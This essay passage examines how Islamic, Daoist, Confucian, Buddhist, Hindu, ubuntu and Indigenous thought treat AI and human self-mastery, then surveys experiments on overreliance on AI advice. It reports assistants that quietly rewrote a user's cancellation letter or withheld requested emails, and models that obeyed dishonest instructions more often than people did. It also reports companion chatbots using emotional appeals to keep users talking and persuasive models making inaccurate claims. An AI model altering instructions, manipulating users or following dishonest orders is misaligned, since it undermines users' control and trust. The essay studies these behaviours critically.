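Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, treat the use of machine learning for interpretation as both a theological and a technical question. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, draw on *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, to guide how people develop and use AI in general. Many Muslim writers on AI begin from the purposes of Islamic law. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, listed five things that the law protects: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Jurists traditionally explain the ban on wine as protecting the intellect. A machine that left its users unable to think for themselves would seem to threaten the intellect too, though more slowly than wine does.

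Jurists also rank benefits as essentials, needs and refinements. Some Muslim ethicists argue that hospitals should not adopt a program that diagnoses patients faster than doctors do but makes more fatal mistakes, since speed is a refinement and life is an essential. That seems right, but the same ranking would oblige a hospital to use a program that made fewer fatal mistakes, even if its doctors' skills declined.

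These ethicists also want technology to leave room for virtue. They argue that driving teaches people responsibility and empathy, so self-driving cars might prevent accidents without making their passengers any better-tempered. But people can also practise patience at home, and more than a million people a year die on the world's roads. If self-driving cars could save many of them, it would be hard to justify asking pedestrians to risk an essential, their lives, so that drivers can practise patience.

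*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) describes two ways of understanding *maslaha*, the good that Islamic law aims at. Under the first, Muslims may favour whatever produces the most welfare, which would support building powerful AI if it cures diseases. Under the second, they have duties that no amount of welfare can outweigh. Muslim scholars and AI professionals who met in Lahore in December 2021 agreed that preventing harm comes before gaining benefits, but that certain or highly probable harms count for more than speculative ones. So a Muslim who thinks a machine takeover is likely has a strong reason to oppose superintelligence, while one who thinks it far-fetched may worry more about harms that have already happened.

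Intention matters here because the Prophet said that actions are judged by their intentions. Yaqub Chaudhary, who has written on Islam and AI, warned in 2024 with his Cambridge colleague Jonnie Penn that companies may soon use AI to predict and influence what people intend to do, and sell that knowledge. They were writing about markets, but a believer has an extra reason to worry. An assistant might learn that a man gives most generously late at night, after looking at pictures of his children, and ask him for a donation then. The charity would get the money, but he may find it hard to say how far the intention was his.

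## Daoist, Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu, African and Indigenous accounts

The best-known story about a machine in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic whose oldest parts date from about the fourth century BC, is about a man who refuses to use one. Jews, Christians and Muslims often begin by asking what God has placed under human rule, but the *Zhuangzi* does not describe God giving humans rule over anything.

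### The gardener and the lever

The story comes from chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*, *天地* (Heaven and Earth), which the Chinese Text Project provides in Chinese and in James Legge's English translation. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his vegetables with a jar he carries up from a well. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever that can water a hundred plots in a day with little effort. The gardener looks angry, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that ingenious machines lead to ingenious ways of doing things, which give people a scheming mind. Such a mind loses its simplicity, the spirit becomes unsettled, and the Dao, the Way that all things follow, can't dwell there. He says he knows about the lever but would be ashamed to use it.

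Legge's "scheming mind" is *ji xin* in Chinese, which *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* translates more literally as "machine heart". The gardener seems to think that a man who gets used to seeking more output from less effort will start to treat everything that way, perhaps including his friends. He isn't worried that the lever will break or that he will forget how to carry a jar. He expects a single lever to start in one man the habit that Ellul described in a whole society.

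A lever seems unlikely to do so much harm. The gardener's jar, well and channels are contrivances too, and he doesn't think they have harmed him. His anger at a polite question also suggests that his spirit was already unsettled. The argument is more convincing for machines that repeatedly prompt their users to calculate. A woman whose watch scores every run may find after a year that she no longer enjoys a slow run with a friend.

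Zigong walks thirty *li*, a journey of several hours, before he recovers from his shame. He tells his disciples that Confucius taught him to seek great results with little effort, but that he now thinks sages live differently. When Confucius hears about it, he says that the gardener "knows the first thing, but not the sequel to it", because he governs what is inside him and neglects what is outside. Guo Xiang, who edited the *Zhuangzi* around AD 300, took this to mean that the gardener's simplicity is false, since he rejects the present. Other readers think Confucius concedes defeat, because he ends by asking what he and Zigong could ever know of such arts. If Guo was right, a truly simple person could use the lever and live among other people without his heart changing.

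Other passages praise a person's mastery of a tool. In chapter 3, a cook explains that he has used one knife for nineteen years without sharpening it, because he lets it slide through the gaps between an ox's joints. Chapter 12, however, criticizes trying to master the world by cleverness. In it, the sage Xu You warns against giving the throne to a shrewd and quick-witted man, who would become "the slave of everything he initiated".

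In the same chapter, a man called Ji Che describes a great sage who would reform people's customs so gently that they would seem to act from their own nature and would never know what had changed them. Pettit would count such a ruler as a master, and a company that shapes its users' tastes could quote Ji Che in its defence. A Daoist could answer that the sage rules by *wuwei*, or "doing nothing", which means imposing no aims of his own, whereas the company wants to sell something. But people who never know what changed them can't check whether their ruler has aims of his own.

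### Confucian self-mastery

Confucians are less suspicious of mastery. Xunzi, who wrote in the third century BC, asked why people should admire Heaven instead of managing what it provides. He also quoted a saying that the gentleman makes servants of things, while the petty man is their servant. In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, Confucius defines *ren*, or humaneness, as mastering oneself and returning to ritual. Ritual includes funerals and sacrifices, as well as greeting a guest or speaking to one's father. A person becomes who she is by doing these things as a daughter, a colleague and a friend, and she gets better at them over decades.

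On a Confucian account, a machine can harm a person by doing something well that she needed to do herself. Confucius complained that people thought they were good children if they fed their parents, although people also feed dogs and horses. A son who buys a robot to feed his father has met only the standard that Confucius rejected. Confucius also said that if he did not take part in a sacrifice in person, it was as though he had not sacrificed.

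The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of such practice moral deskilling, and Pak-Hang Wong argued in *Rituals and Machines* (2019) that Confucian ritual offers a way to resist it. But a robot that lifts and washes the father could leave the son with enough energy to talk to him, so a Confucian would have to consider how the son spends his evenings.

Machines might help with moral training. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues proposed in 2020, on Confucian grounds, that robots should rebuke people who give them immoral orders. The idea has a precedent in Confucius, who expected ministers to correct their rulers. But he also warned that people governed by punishments learn to stay out of trouble without learning shame, and someone who behaves well only while a robot is listening hasn't learned shame either. The city of Guiyang displays an android of Wang Yangming, the Confucian philosopher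 who died in 1529. Wang taught that nobody knows what it is to be a good son until he has been one, so by his standard the android can't know his philosophy, though it can recite it.

*Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), edited by Bing Song, collects essays in which mostly Chinese philosophers discuss AI from Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist points of view. It grew out of Berggruen Institute meetings in Beijing. Stefania Travagnin, a scholar of Chinese Buddhism, discusses it in Campbell and Cheong's *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023) and finds three recurring ideas: Chinese thinkers avoid dividing the world into opposites, don't put human beings at its centre, and regard change as inevitable and often useful. The introduction concludes that Chinese philosophies are more inclined than Western ones to welcome novelties such as AI.

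Travagnin finds "nationalistic tones" in this comparison, which also leaves out disagreements among the ancient philosophers. Xunzi, for example, ranked human beings above everything else because fire has energy, plants have life and animals have awareness, but only people also have a sense of what is right. Someone who expects constant change can still think a particular change is bad. The most important question for a Confucian is whether people can keep their traditional values while bringing AI into their lives, and Travagnin notes that the answer is still uncertain.

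A harsher objection is that the roles themselves did harm. In Lu Xun's story *Diary of a Madman* (1918), the narrator opens a history book about benevolence and morality and reads the words "eat people" between the lines. Confucian families often expected a young wife to obey her husband's parents and nurse them until they died. For her, the freedom gained from a care robot might far outweigh the loss of moral practice.

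### Buddhism without a sovereign

Most Buddhists deny that there is any fixed self to cultivate. In his second sermon, by traditional count, the Buddha argues for this on the grounds that people lack mastery over themselves. If the body were the self, he says, a person could make it be as she wished, but she can't. He says the same of feelings, perceptions, habits and consciousness. On this view, a machine can't displace a self that controls a person's body and mind, because no such self exists.

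Buddhists value self-control even though they teach that there is no permanent self. In the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of verses, the Buddha says that conquering oneself is a greater victory than conquering thousands of men in battle. Buddhists usually reconcile the two teachings by saying that practice can train a stream of thoughts and habits even if nobody owns it. This implies that other people, such as advertisers, can train it too.

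Peter Hershock's *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) is about this danger. Hershock distinguishes tools, which people can put down, from technologies, which are systems of relationships that people can't leave. Someone who switches off her phone still lives among people who arrange their friendships and jobs by phone. Companies collect attention, along with data about what holds it, and use both to predict and supply what people will want next. Buddhists regard craving as the cause of suffering. On Hershock's understanding of karma, people's intentions and actions produce more experience of the same kind. Someone who keeps getting what she wants therefore becomes better at wanting, a result he calls a colonization of consciousness.

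The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori is best known for suggesting that almost-human robots make people uneasy. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, first published in Japanese in 1974, he argued that everything in the universe, including machines, has Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. He thought people and machines shape each other, so he rejected the idea that people are masters and machines are slaves. A driver steers her car, for example, but driving it also shapes where she looks and how long she expects a journey to feel. Mori thought that engineers who recognised Buddha-nature in machines would design better ones.

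Hershock can accept that people and machines shape each other. This makes his warning more serious, because a machine built to hold attention will shape people who can't direct their own. For a remedy, Mori relied on the engineer's insight, but Hershock thinks people face a conflict among things they value, such as convenience and freedom of attention, which no engineer can solve for them. Hershock seems closer to the truth about commercial systems, because an enlightened engineer may work for a company that earns money from every extra minute of use.

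Buddhists also disagree about Mori's starting point. Theravada Buddhists, who predominate in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, don't generally teach that everything has Buddha-nature, and even in China the eighth-century monk Zhanran had to argue at length that walls and stones have it. Travagnin reports that several Chinese monastics strongly deny that AI will ever have human levels of consciousness. Some Buddhist schools of psychology would class it as a useful but inert thing under human control. Others suggest that AI might be better placed than people to reach enlightenment because it is affected by fewer defilements, such as greed. A Buddhist who accepts Hershock's argument would reply that a system can encourage greed in its users even if it has none itself.

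Xian'er, a small robot monk at Longquan Temple in Beijing, answers difficult questions by saying that it will have to ask its master, the temple's head priest. Pauline Cheong uses this example to argue that religious robots can strengthen existing leaders instead of replacing them. That is reassuring only if the leader deserves the added authority. Xuecheng, the abbot when Xian'er was built, resigned as head of the Buddhist Association of China in 2018 after two monks accused him of sexually harassing nuns, which he denied. A human novice might have begun to doubt his master, but a robot would keep referring people to him until someone reprogrammed it.

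### "Do as you wish"

The *Bhagavad Gita*, one of the most widely read Hindu scriptures, begins with the warrior Arjuna refusing to fight his own relatives in battle. His charioteer Krishna, who is God in human form, spends most of the poem persuading him to fight. Krishna tells him that he has a right to his actions but never to their results. He adds that nature carries out every action, and that only someone deluded by egotism thinks "I am the doer". The poem therefore treats the belief that one is master of events as an illusion, though it values mastery of one's senses.

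Krishna later lists five causes of any action: the body, the agent, the instruments, the various efforts and the divine. This fits the intensive-care unit fairly well, since the physician, the software and the engineers all contributed to what happened. The list could also become an excuse if everyone on the ward said that nature had done it. But Krishna asks Arjuna to keep working while giving up credit and reward, and he criticises people who merely stop acting. A general who left the fighting to machines but still claimed the victories would be doing the reverse of what Krishna asks, by giving up the work and keeping the credit.

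B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, thought the *Gita*'s teaching was dangerous. Krishna argues that killing destroys only the body, not the soul, and Ambedkar remarked that a lawyer who offered this defence at a murder trial would be sent to an asylum. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer read the *Gita* in Sanskrit. According to the historian James Hijiya, it helped him believe that his duty as a scientist was to make the atomic bomb, and that statesmen should decide how to use it. An engineer at an AI company could similarly believe that their duty is to build the technology and that others should decide how to use it.

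In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna says that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. This would be a strong reason for people to keep some tasks that machines do better. But Krishna ties duties to the four traditional classes of Hindu society, and Ambedkar read the poem as a defence of caste. Anyone who applies the principle to humanity as a whole has to say which duties belong to human beings, and why reserving them for humans isn't a new caste rule.

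Near the end of the Bhagavad Gita, in verse 18.63, Krishna tells Arjuna to reflect fully on what he has heard and then do as he wishes. Krishna presumably knows what Arjuna will conclude, but he waits for Arjuna to reflect. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would instead act on what people would want if they reflected.

The nearby verses make the choice look less free. Two verses earlier, Krishna says that God makes all beings revolve as if mounted on a machine. He also tells Arjuna that his warrior's nature will compel him to fight even if he decides not to. Earlier in the poem, Krishna shows himself devouring the armies, and Arjuna begs him to look human again. Pettit's test requires that Arjuna be able to look his adviser in the eye, which he could hardly do here. Arjuna answers that he will do what Krishna says. Commentators disagree about how much Arjuna decided. Shankara, in about the eighth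 century, held that the true self never acts. Ramanuja, about three centuries later, held that each self does act, but only with God's consent.

Chatbots now give advice in Krishna's voice. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that some Indian chatbots based on the *Gita* had condoned killing in the name of duty. Krishna was advising a man he knew well about one war, but the chatbots were answering strangers. A program that gave its reasons and then told the user to think them over would be closer to verse 18.63, though an angry user might still mistake those reasons for an order from God.

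### A person through other persons

Writers on *ubuntu*, an ethic associated with southern Africa, focus on what people owe one another, and they often quote the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In a 2020 paper, Sabelo Mhlambi used ubuntu to argue against the belief that reason makes someone a person. He argued that Western thinkers who held this belief had often excluded women and colonised peoples from full personhood, and that AI developers had inherited this belief. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), his thesis is that the harms of automated decision-making are essentially violations of relational personhood. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that for Mhlambi, people show that they are persons by how they try to bring out their connections with others.

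If reasoning makes someone a person, a machine that reasons better than people may seem to be a better person, with a stronger claim to rule. Mhlambi's ubuntu account gives the machine no such advantage, because it might reason brilliantly and still have no real relationships. But the account might favour a less intelligent machine that had become part of a family's life, so ubuntu does not by itself keep people in charge.

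In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), Tiribelli and Mhlambi propose using ubuntu and relational theories of autonomy to rethink the principle of autonomy in AI guidelines. They argue that the usual principle misses harms linked to colonial history, which fall hardest on already marginalised people. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) applies a relational view to consent. A man who sends his DNA to a company also reveals something about his sister, who never agreed, although guidelines usually assume that each person can decide what happens to their own data.

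*Beyond the Algorithm* applies the idea to medicine. A program may correctly identify a patient's risk and recommend the best-tested treatment, yet fail to account for her family obligations or her ability to keep the treatment up. If it correctly diagnoses a grandmother who looks after four children alone and prescribes weekly hospital visits, somebody still has to talk to her about the children.

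African philosophers disagree about how much authority the community should have. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian, argued in 1984 that people become persons by taking part in a community, and that they can fail to become persons. Kwame Gyekye of Ghana thought this gave the community too much power, since people can criticise its customs and have rights that don't depend on its approval. According to the University of Cape Town, Mensah and van Wynsberghe criticise patriarchal readings of ubuntu from a feminist perspective. If the older men of a village agreed to let a program allocate its land, their agreement wouldn't reduce the program's power over their daughters.

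Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that ubuntu can guide people who build or regulate AI. He asks how a developer should turn the saying "a person is a person through other persons" into a design. He notes that South Africa's interim constitution mentioned ubuntu but the present one doesn't, and he cites the philosophers Matolino and Kwindingwi, who argue that industry and modern life have displaced the conditions in which ubuntu existed. He also found that, among the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, only Benin's reflects ubuntu, and only indirectly, by listing solidarity and similar concepts.

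Some of these objections don't refute Mhlambi's argument. An ethic can be right even if few people live by it, and Prunkl found that guidelines on AI are vague about autonomy too. But Yilma is right that a regulator can't enforce a proverb, and defenders of ubuntu partly agree. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, which takes an ubuntu-inspired approach to who should be responsible for medical AI, concedes that ubuntu defies a single definition.

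A 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights makes a more definite demand, listing freedom from "domination of one people by another" among African values. Yilma replies that this value is not uniquely African, which is true but no reason to drop it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* discusses how countries that start from behind can adopt AI so that it builds their own capability instead of reinforcing dependence. A health ministry that rents its diagnostic software from a foreign company may serve its patients well for years, but if the price doubles, it may have no one who can run the clinics without the software.

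### Machines as relatives

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) ask whether people could treat machines as relatives. They reject the choice between servant and master that is usually assumed in debates over which of the two machines will be. The four Indigenous authors draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and insist that they do not speak for any nation. They were responding to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and criticised it for keeping human flourishing at the centre.

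Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, argues that developers who treat AI as a tool or slave increase their own *mana* (power, life force or prestige) and upset the *pono* (balance or rightness) among people as well as between people and machines. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, starts from the belief that stones have spirits and can speak. AI is made partly of materials from the earth, so in her view anyone in a relationship with AI is also in a relationship with the mines those materials came from. She adds that people can't create a spirit, though one might come to a machine from elsewhere.

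Together the authors say that treating humanlike beings as slaves debases every human relation it touches, "even that of the supposed master". They write as members of peoples whom scientists and preachers once declared not fully human. Navon, by contrast, wants owners to keep calling a robot a servant.

Cree grammar divides things into animate and inanimate, but the division is flexible, and some toys are animate only while a child plays with them. But when Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, suggested at a dinner in 2018 that AI could join the circle of kinship, most of his guests, friends from several Native nations, opposed the idea, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had already developed as "exploitative, capitalist technology". The Cree language expert Keith Goulet was more open to the idea and at once explained how to address an AI as a younger sibling or an older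 sister. He added that he would still treat it differently from his grandchild, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently.

The guest had a good point, because relatives have obligations to one another, and a machine can't meet its obligations if the company that owns it can rewrite it overnight. A company might also welcome customers thinking of its product as a sister. Pechawis accepts that these fears are well grounded but still hopes for kinship, partly because he wants future machines to learn from people other than those who now build them. He suggests that Indigenous developers create AI based on their own values, but he admits that they could produce only a tiny share of the world's AI, since Indigenous people make up about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the US population.

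Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has tried something similar on a small scale. It recorded hundreds of hours of Māori speech with the help of volunteers, built its own speech-recognition system and declined to hand the recordings to large technology companies. The broadcaster describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. This is still a kind of mastery, because Māori speakers largely control what machines do with their language. Tiribelli (2026) argues in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* that mainstream AI ethics fails to address harms to Indigenous peoples' values and identities. Te Hiku's decision suggests one such harm, that a company could teach Māori children a version of their language that no elder had checked.

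### Do these traditions fear machines less?

Song's volume, like many other works, credits Asian traditions with a calmer attitude to intelligent machines. Writers often explain Japan's enthusiasm for robots by its Buddhism and Shinto. But these traditions' old stories include alarming machines. In the *Liezi*, another Daoist classic, an inventor presents a king with a mechanical man who sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines, and the king nearly has the inventor executed. A medieval Buddhist text in Pali describes mechanical guards who protect the Buddha's relics until King Ashoka overcomes them.

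In more recent fiction, Travagnin finds extreme fear of machines that escape human control. Her example is *The Heavenly Creature*, part of a 2012 South Korean film, in which a robot at a temple seems to have reached enlightenment. The monks revere it, but the company that made it considers it a threat to humanity and wants it destroyed.

Even a scripture that expressed no fear of machines wouldn't show how its readers feel about them. Most people in China have probably never studied the *Zhuangzi*, and those who have also follow the news and worry about their jobs. People may welcome machines for non-religious reasons, such as having seen new technology and rising incomes arrive together. Travagnin suggests viewing Xian'er and the android of Wang Yangming in the context of Made in China 2025, the government's plan for advanced industry. To isolate the effect of Buddhism, researchers could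 compare devout and indifferent Buddhists in the same city, since surveys that compare whole countries, including Japan, can't separate religion from the countries' other differences.

The theologian Ilona Nord, also writing in Campbell and Cheong, thinks it doesn't help to sort cultures into those friendly to technology and those critical of it. Such sorting also hides what people fear. Pechawis writes that he fears powerful machines that work for governments and corporations and repeat their creators' mistakes, with greater consequences and less accountability to the public. He isn't worried about a rogue superintelligence like Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, so a survey limited to whether robots will take over would count him as unafraid of machines.

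## What controlled experiments show

Controlled experiments can separate causes that usually occur together. Experimenters randomly assign people to work with one machine, a different machine or none, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the machine rather than from the people's faith, schooling or country. Several recent experiments test premises of the arguments about autonomy and mastery this way, though usually in a single session.

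### Following a machine that is wrong

Only a bad ranking would show whether the physician checks the list or just signs it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people good and bad advice on puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In one well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

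In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people worked alone, and the rest had ChatGPT available on the screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it wasn't. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they rejected 7% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. They were also more confident than the people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

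Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the whole. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, they classified as surrender 73% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer.

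That figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought of ten cents, asked the chatbot and read "ten cents" counts as having surrendered, though the chatbot only confirmed her mistake. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage. It was also fairly reasonable for participants to trust the chatbot, because they didn't know the researchers had tampered with it.

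The third experiment weakens this last excuse. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right, so they could see the chatbot failing. They rejected 42% of its wrong answers, about twice as many as the other participants. Even so, they got only 46% of those puzzles right, compared with 64% when they had to work without the chatbot.

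In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose an AI model that almost always got these details wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it.

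When the researchers offered no reward for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for people with AI. The AI must therefore have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

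Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten for a wrong one helped a little. They asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. But in an experiment that reminded them of these stakes before every question, they still declined to answer only 8% of the time with AI, compared with 41% without it. Showing people the advice without their asking had much the same effect.

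Film trivia is an unusual subject, and newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right makes people admit ignorance less often to the same degree. The physician's software and Bainbridge's automated plants usually work well, and her argument about vigilance suggests that rare failures would be harder to catch.

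### Making people think first

Some designers try to prevent this by asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested the idea on 130 people in Britain, using the bat-and-ball problem and one other puzzle. People without ChatGPT scored 33%, and those who had it from the start scored 49%. A third group, who could answer first and consult ChatGPT afterwards, scored 67%.

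The third group did better by relying on ChatGPT more, so their result isn't quite evidence for independent thought. They scored only 38% on the first attempt, then consulted ChatGPT about twice as much as the people who had it from the start. Its answers were always correct in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that thinking first would protect anyone from a wrong answer.

Experiments on reducing over-reliance on machine advice have had mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgment first, or holding back the machine's advice, reduces over-reliance in one-off decisions more dependably than explaining the advice. But three measures of this type failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took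 less effort than solving the problem. An explanation would therefore probably help the physician little if she had to go through thousands of patients' records to check it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter measures improved people's decisions but made the software less pleasant to use. A company that competes for customers therefore has a reason to leave such measures out.

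Bainbridge worried about what operators could do once the machine was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to that concern. In August 2026, its researchers had people practise fractions, some with an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without it. The paper reports that feedback designed to make people think about their own learning reduced how much they left to the assistant. Such a test can show whether someone has learned to add fractions, but not whether an adult who already knew how would forget after years of not needing to.

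### Letting a machine do the cheating

People also give orders to machines, and how they do so seems to affect their own honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. In their main game, a participant sees the result of a die roll and earns more by reporting a higher number.

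When participants themselves reported the rolls, about 95% were honest. When they wrote rules that told a machine what to report for each number, about 75% were. Even fewer were honest when they chose the examples the machine would learn from. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, 12–16% were honest.

A person who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to state the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money without mentioning a lie. Whoever turned the dial still knew what it was for and can answer for it, so there is no responsibility gap. But people seem to feel less responsible when they leave the details to a machine, and most instructions to an AI agent leave them out.

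Another possible explanation is that some participants took a dial with "profit" at one end as permission, and thought they were playing the game as the researchers intended. The sums were small, and the money came only from a research budget. Someone who sets a pricing program to "maximise revenue" knows that customers will pay for it, and might be more careful, but might also have more to gain.

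Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, for either another person or an AI model. Of the people who received fully dishonest instructions, 25–40% carried them out, compared with 58–98% for the AI models. An explicit ban on cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. These results give only modest support to the premise that a tyrant would get more obedience from machines than from clerks, because the game involved no tyrant and developers can train later models to refuse more often.

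### Persuasion

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, released a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Losing an argument doesn't make anyone less autonomous. If a woman gives to a malaria charity because a chatbot has correctly shown her how many lives a mosquito net saves, she is acting on a reason she can examine and make her own. She may govern herself better than before. In a 2024 study of about 2,200 Americans, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI that responded to the specific evidence people gave for a conspiracy theory weakened their belief in it by about a fifth on average,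 and the change lasted at least two months.

The same woman would lose some of her autonomy if the chatbot had invented the figure, hidden the fact that the charity was paying for the conversation, or worked on her guilt about her mother until she gave in. False reasons may be the most common problem. In a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 British participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. Some of the people persuaded may therefore have carefully weighed reasons that were false.

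Chatbots can influence people through emotional pressure, without giving them reasons. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied companion chatbots that made emotional appeals when users tried to say goodbye. The appeals kept people in the conversation mainly by making them curious or angry, not through enjoyment.

The size of an effect therefore doesn't show whether persuasion has harmed anyone's autonomy. Following Prunkl, researchers could tell the donors a month later how the machine had chosen its arguments, and ask whether they still stood by their gifts. A donor who did could reasonably claim to have made the decision herself.

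### The letter that changed the order

An assistant might change what a person does without persuading her, while appearing to carry out her instructions. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested this on 360 American adults. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a new company and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After the main investor pulled out most of its money, every participant chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

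One group got the letter they had asked for, which cancelled an investment, and 88% of them sent it. A second group of 60 people got a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change. Of these, 45 sent it and seven sent a letter that cancelled the investment. This group rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision or change their minds than the first group rated theirs. In the remaining groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision, or asked whether people wanted its opinion before it wrote anything. Only 47–61% of these people sent a letter, but every letter sent said what they had asked for.

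Not all of the 45 were deceived into acting against their wishes. Afterwards, 34 of them said they preferred suspension, but so did 43% of the people with the obedient assistant, so some of the 34 would probably have changed their minds anyway. The other 11 still wanted to cancel but had sent a letter that didn't cancel. The participants couldn't edit the letter. The money also wasn't real, and people might read more carefully if they were about to lose their savings.

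Like Wiener's Roman, the people who sent the altered letter gave orders but were not in control. The assistants that objected did not alter people's letters, which also suggests that an assistant that argues may leave its user more in control than one that quietly improves on the user's instructions.

In the experiment with people, Yang had written all the assistant's replies in advance. A separate study tested six real models. In ten rounds of conversation, each model helped a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies provided that email. In 36, the model wrote an email saying the plan was only paused or delayed, and in 45 it withheld the email.

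In another scenario, an executive wanted to reverse an earlier decision about dismissing an employee. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested message in 4 of 45 runs and usually asked for an explanation first, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied every time, so their reluctance came from what the user had said before.

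The simulated users gave no reason for changing course, and a good human assistant might well have asked for one. But an assistant who disagrees with a letter should say so, not write a different one without mentioning it.

### Scoring assistants on human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such behaviour more broadly. Their *HumanAgencyBench*, released in September 2025, scores an AI assistant on six dimensions:

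- asking clarifying questions when a request leaves out something important
- avoiding attempts to manipulate the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries, for example by not posing as a friend or partner

The researchers gave 20 models 500 simulated requests for each dimension of support for users' agency and used another language model to score the replies. They found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. More capable models didn't consistently support agency better, so developers can't assume that improving their models' capabilities will fix the problem.

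These scores describe models that developers have largely replaced. Yang's tests involve more recent models, but they cover only a narrow kind of conflict and don't update the six scores. A high-scoring response is also not always what a user needs. Someone who asks for a train time doesn't want a lesson in reading timetables, and an assistant that insisted on teaching her would be ignoring her wishes to support her agency. The benchmark rates what an assistant writes, so researchers would have to follow real users to learn whether a high-scoring assistant leaves them better able to run their own lives.

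### Reminders of God

Several of the religious arguments suggest that faith should affect how far people defer to machines, but they disagree on the direction. A believer might distrust a machine as an idol, or might defer to it more readily because she is used to accepting guidance from something wiser than herself. In 2023, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright published experiments in which they led participants to think about God and then measured whether those participants accepted advice from AI. Other researchers tried to repeat the work and then challenged it, so it is too uncertain to support either side.

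Effects of such reminders have failed to replicate before. A 2012 paper reported that looking at a picture of Rodin's *Thinker* weakened people's belief in God, but another team repeated the experiment with many more people and found no such effect. Even a reliable result would only show the effect of a thought that lasted a few minutes, whereas Navon, Taha and the Confucians are concerned with habits that people form over years.

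### Years and power

People govern their own lives over years, so someone who lets a chatbot answer questions about films for 15 minutes may still be capable of running their own affairs. To test whether ten years with an assistant would change that, researchers would have to persuade some people to go without one for ten years while their employers, schools and friends kept using theirs. Studies of doctors at work cover longer periods, but researchers usually can't assign the doctors at random.

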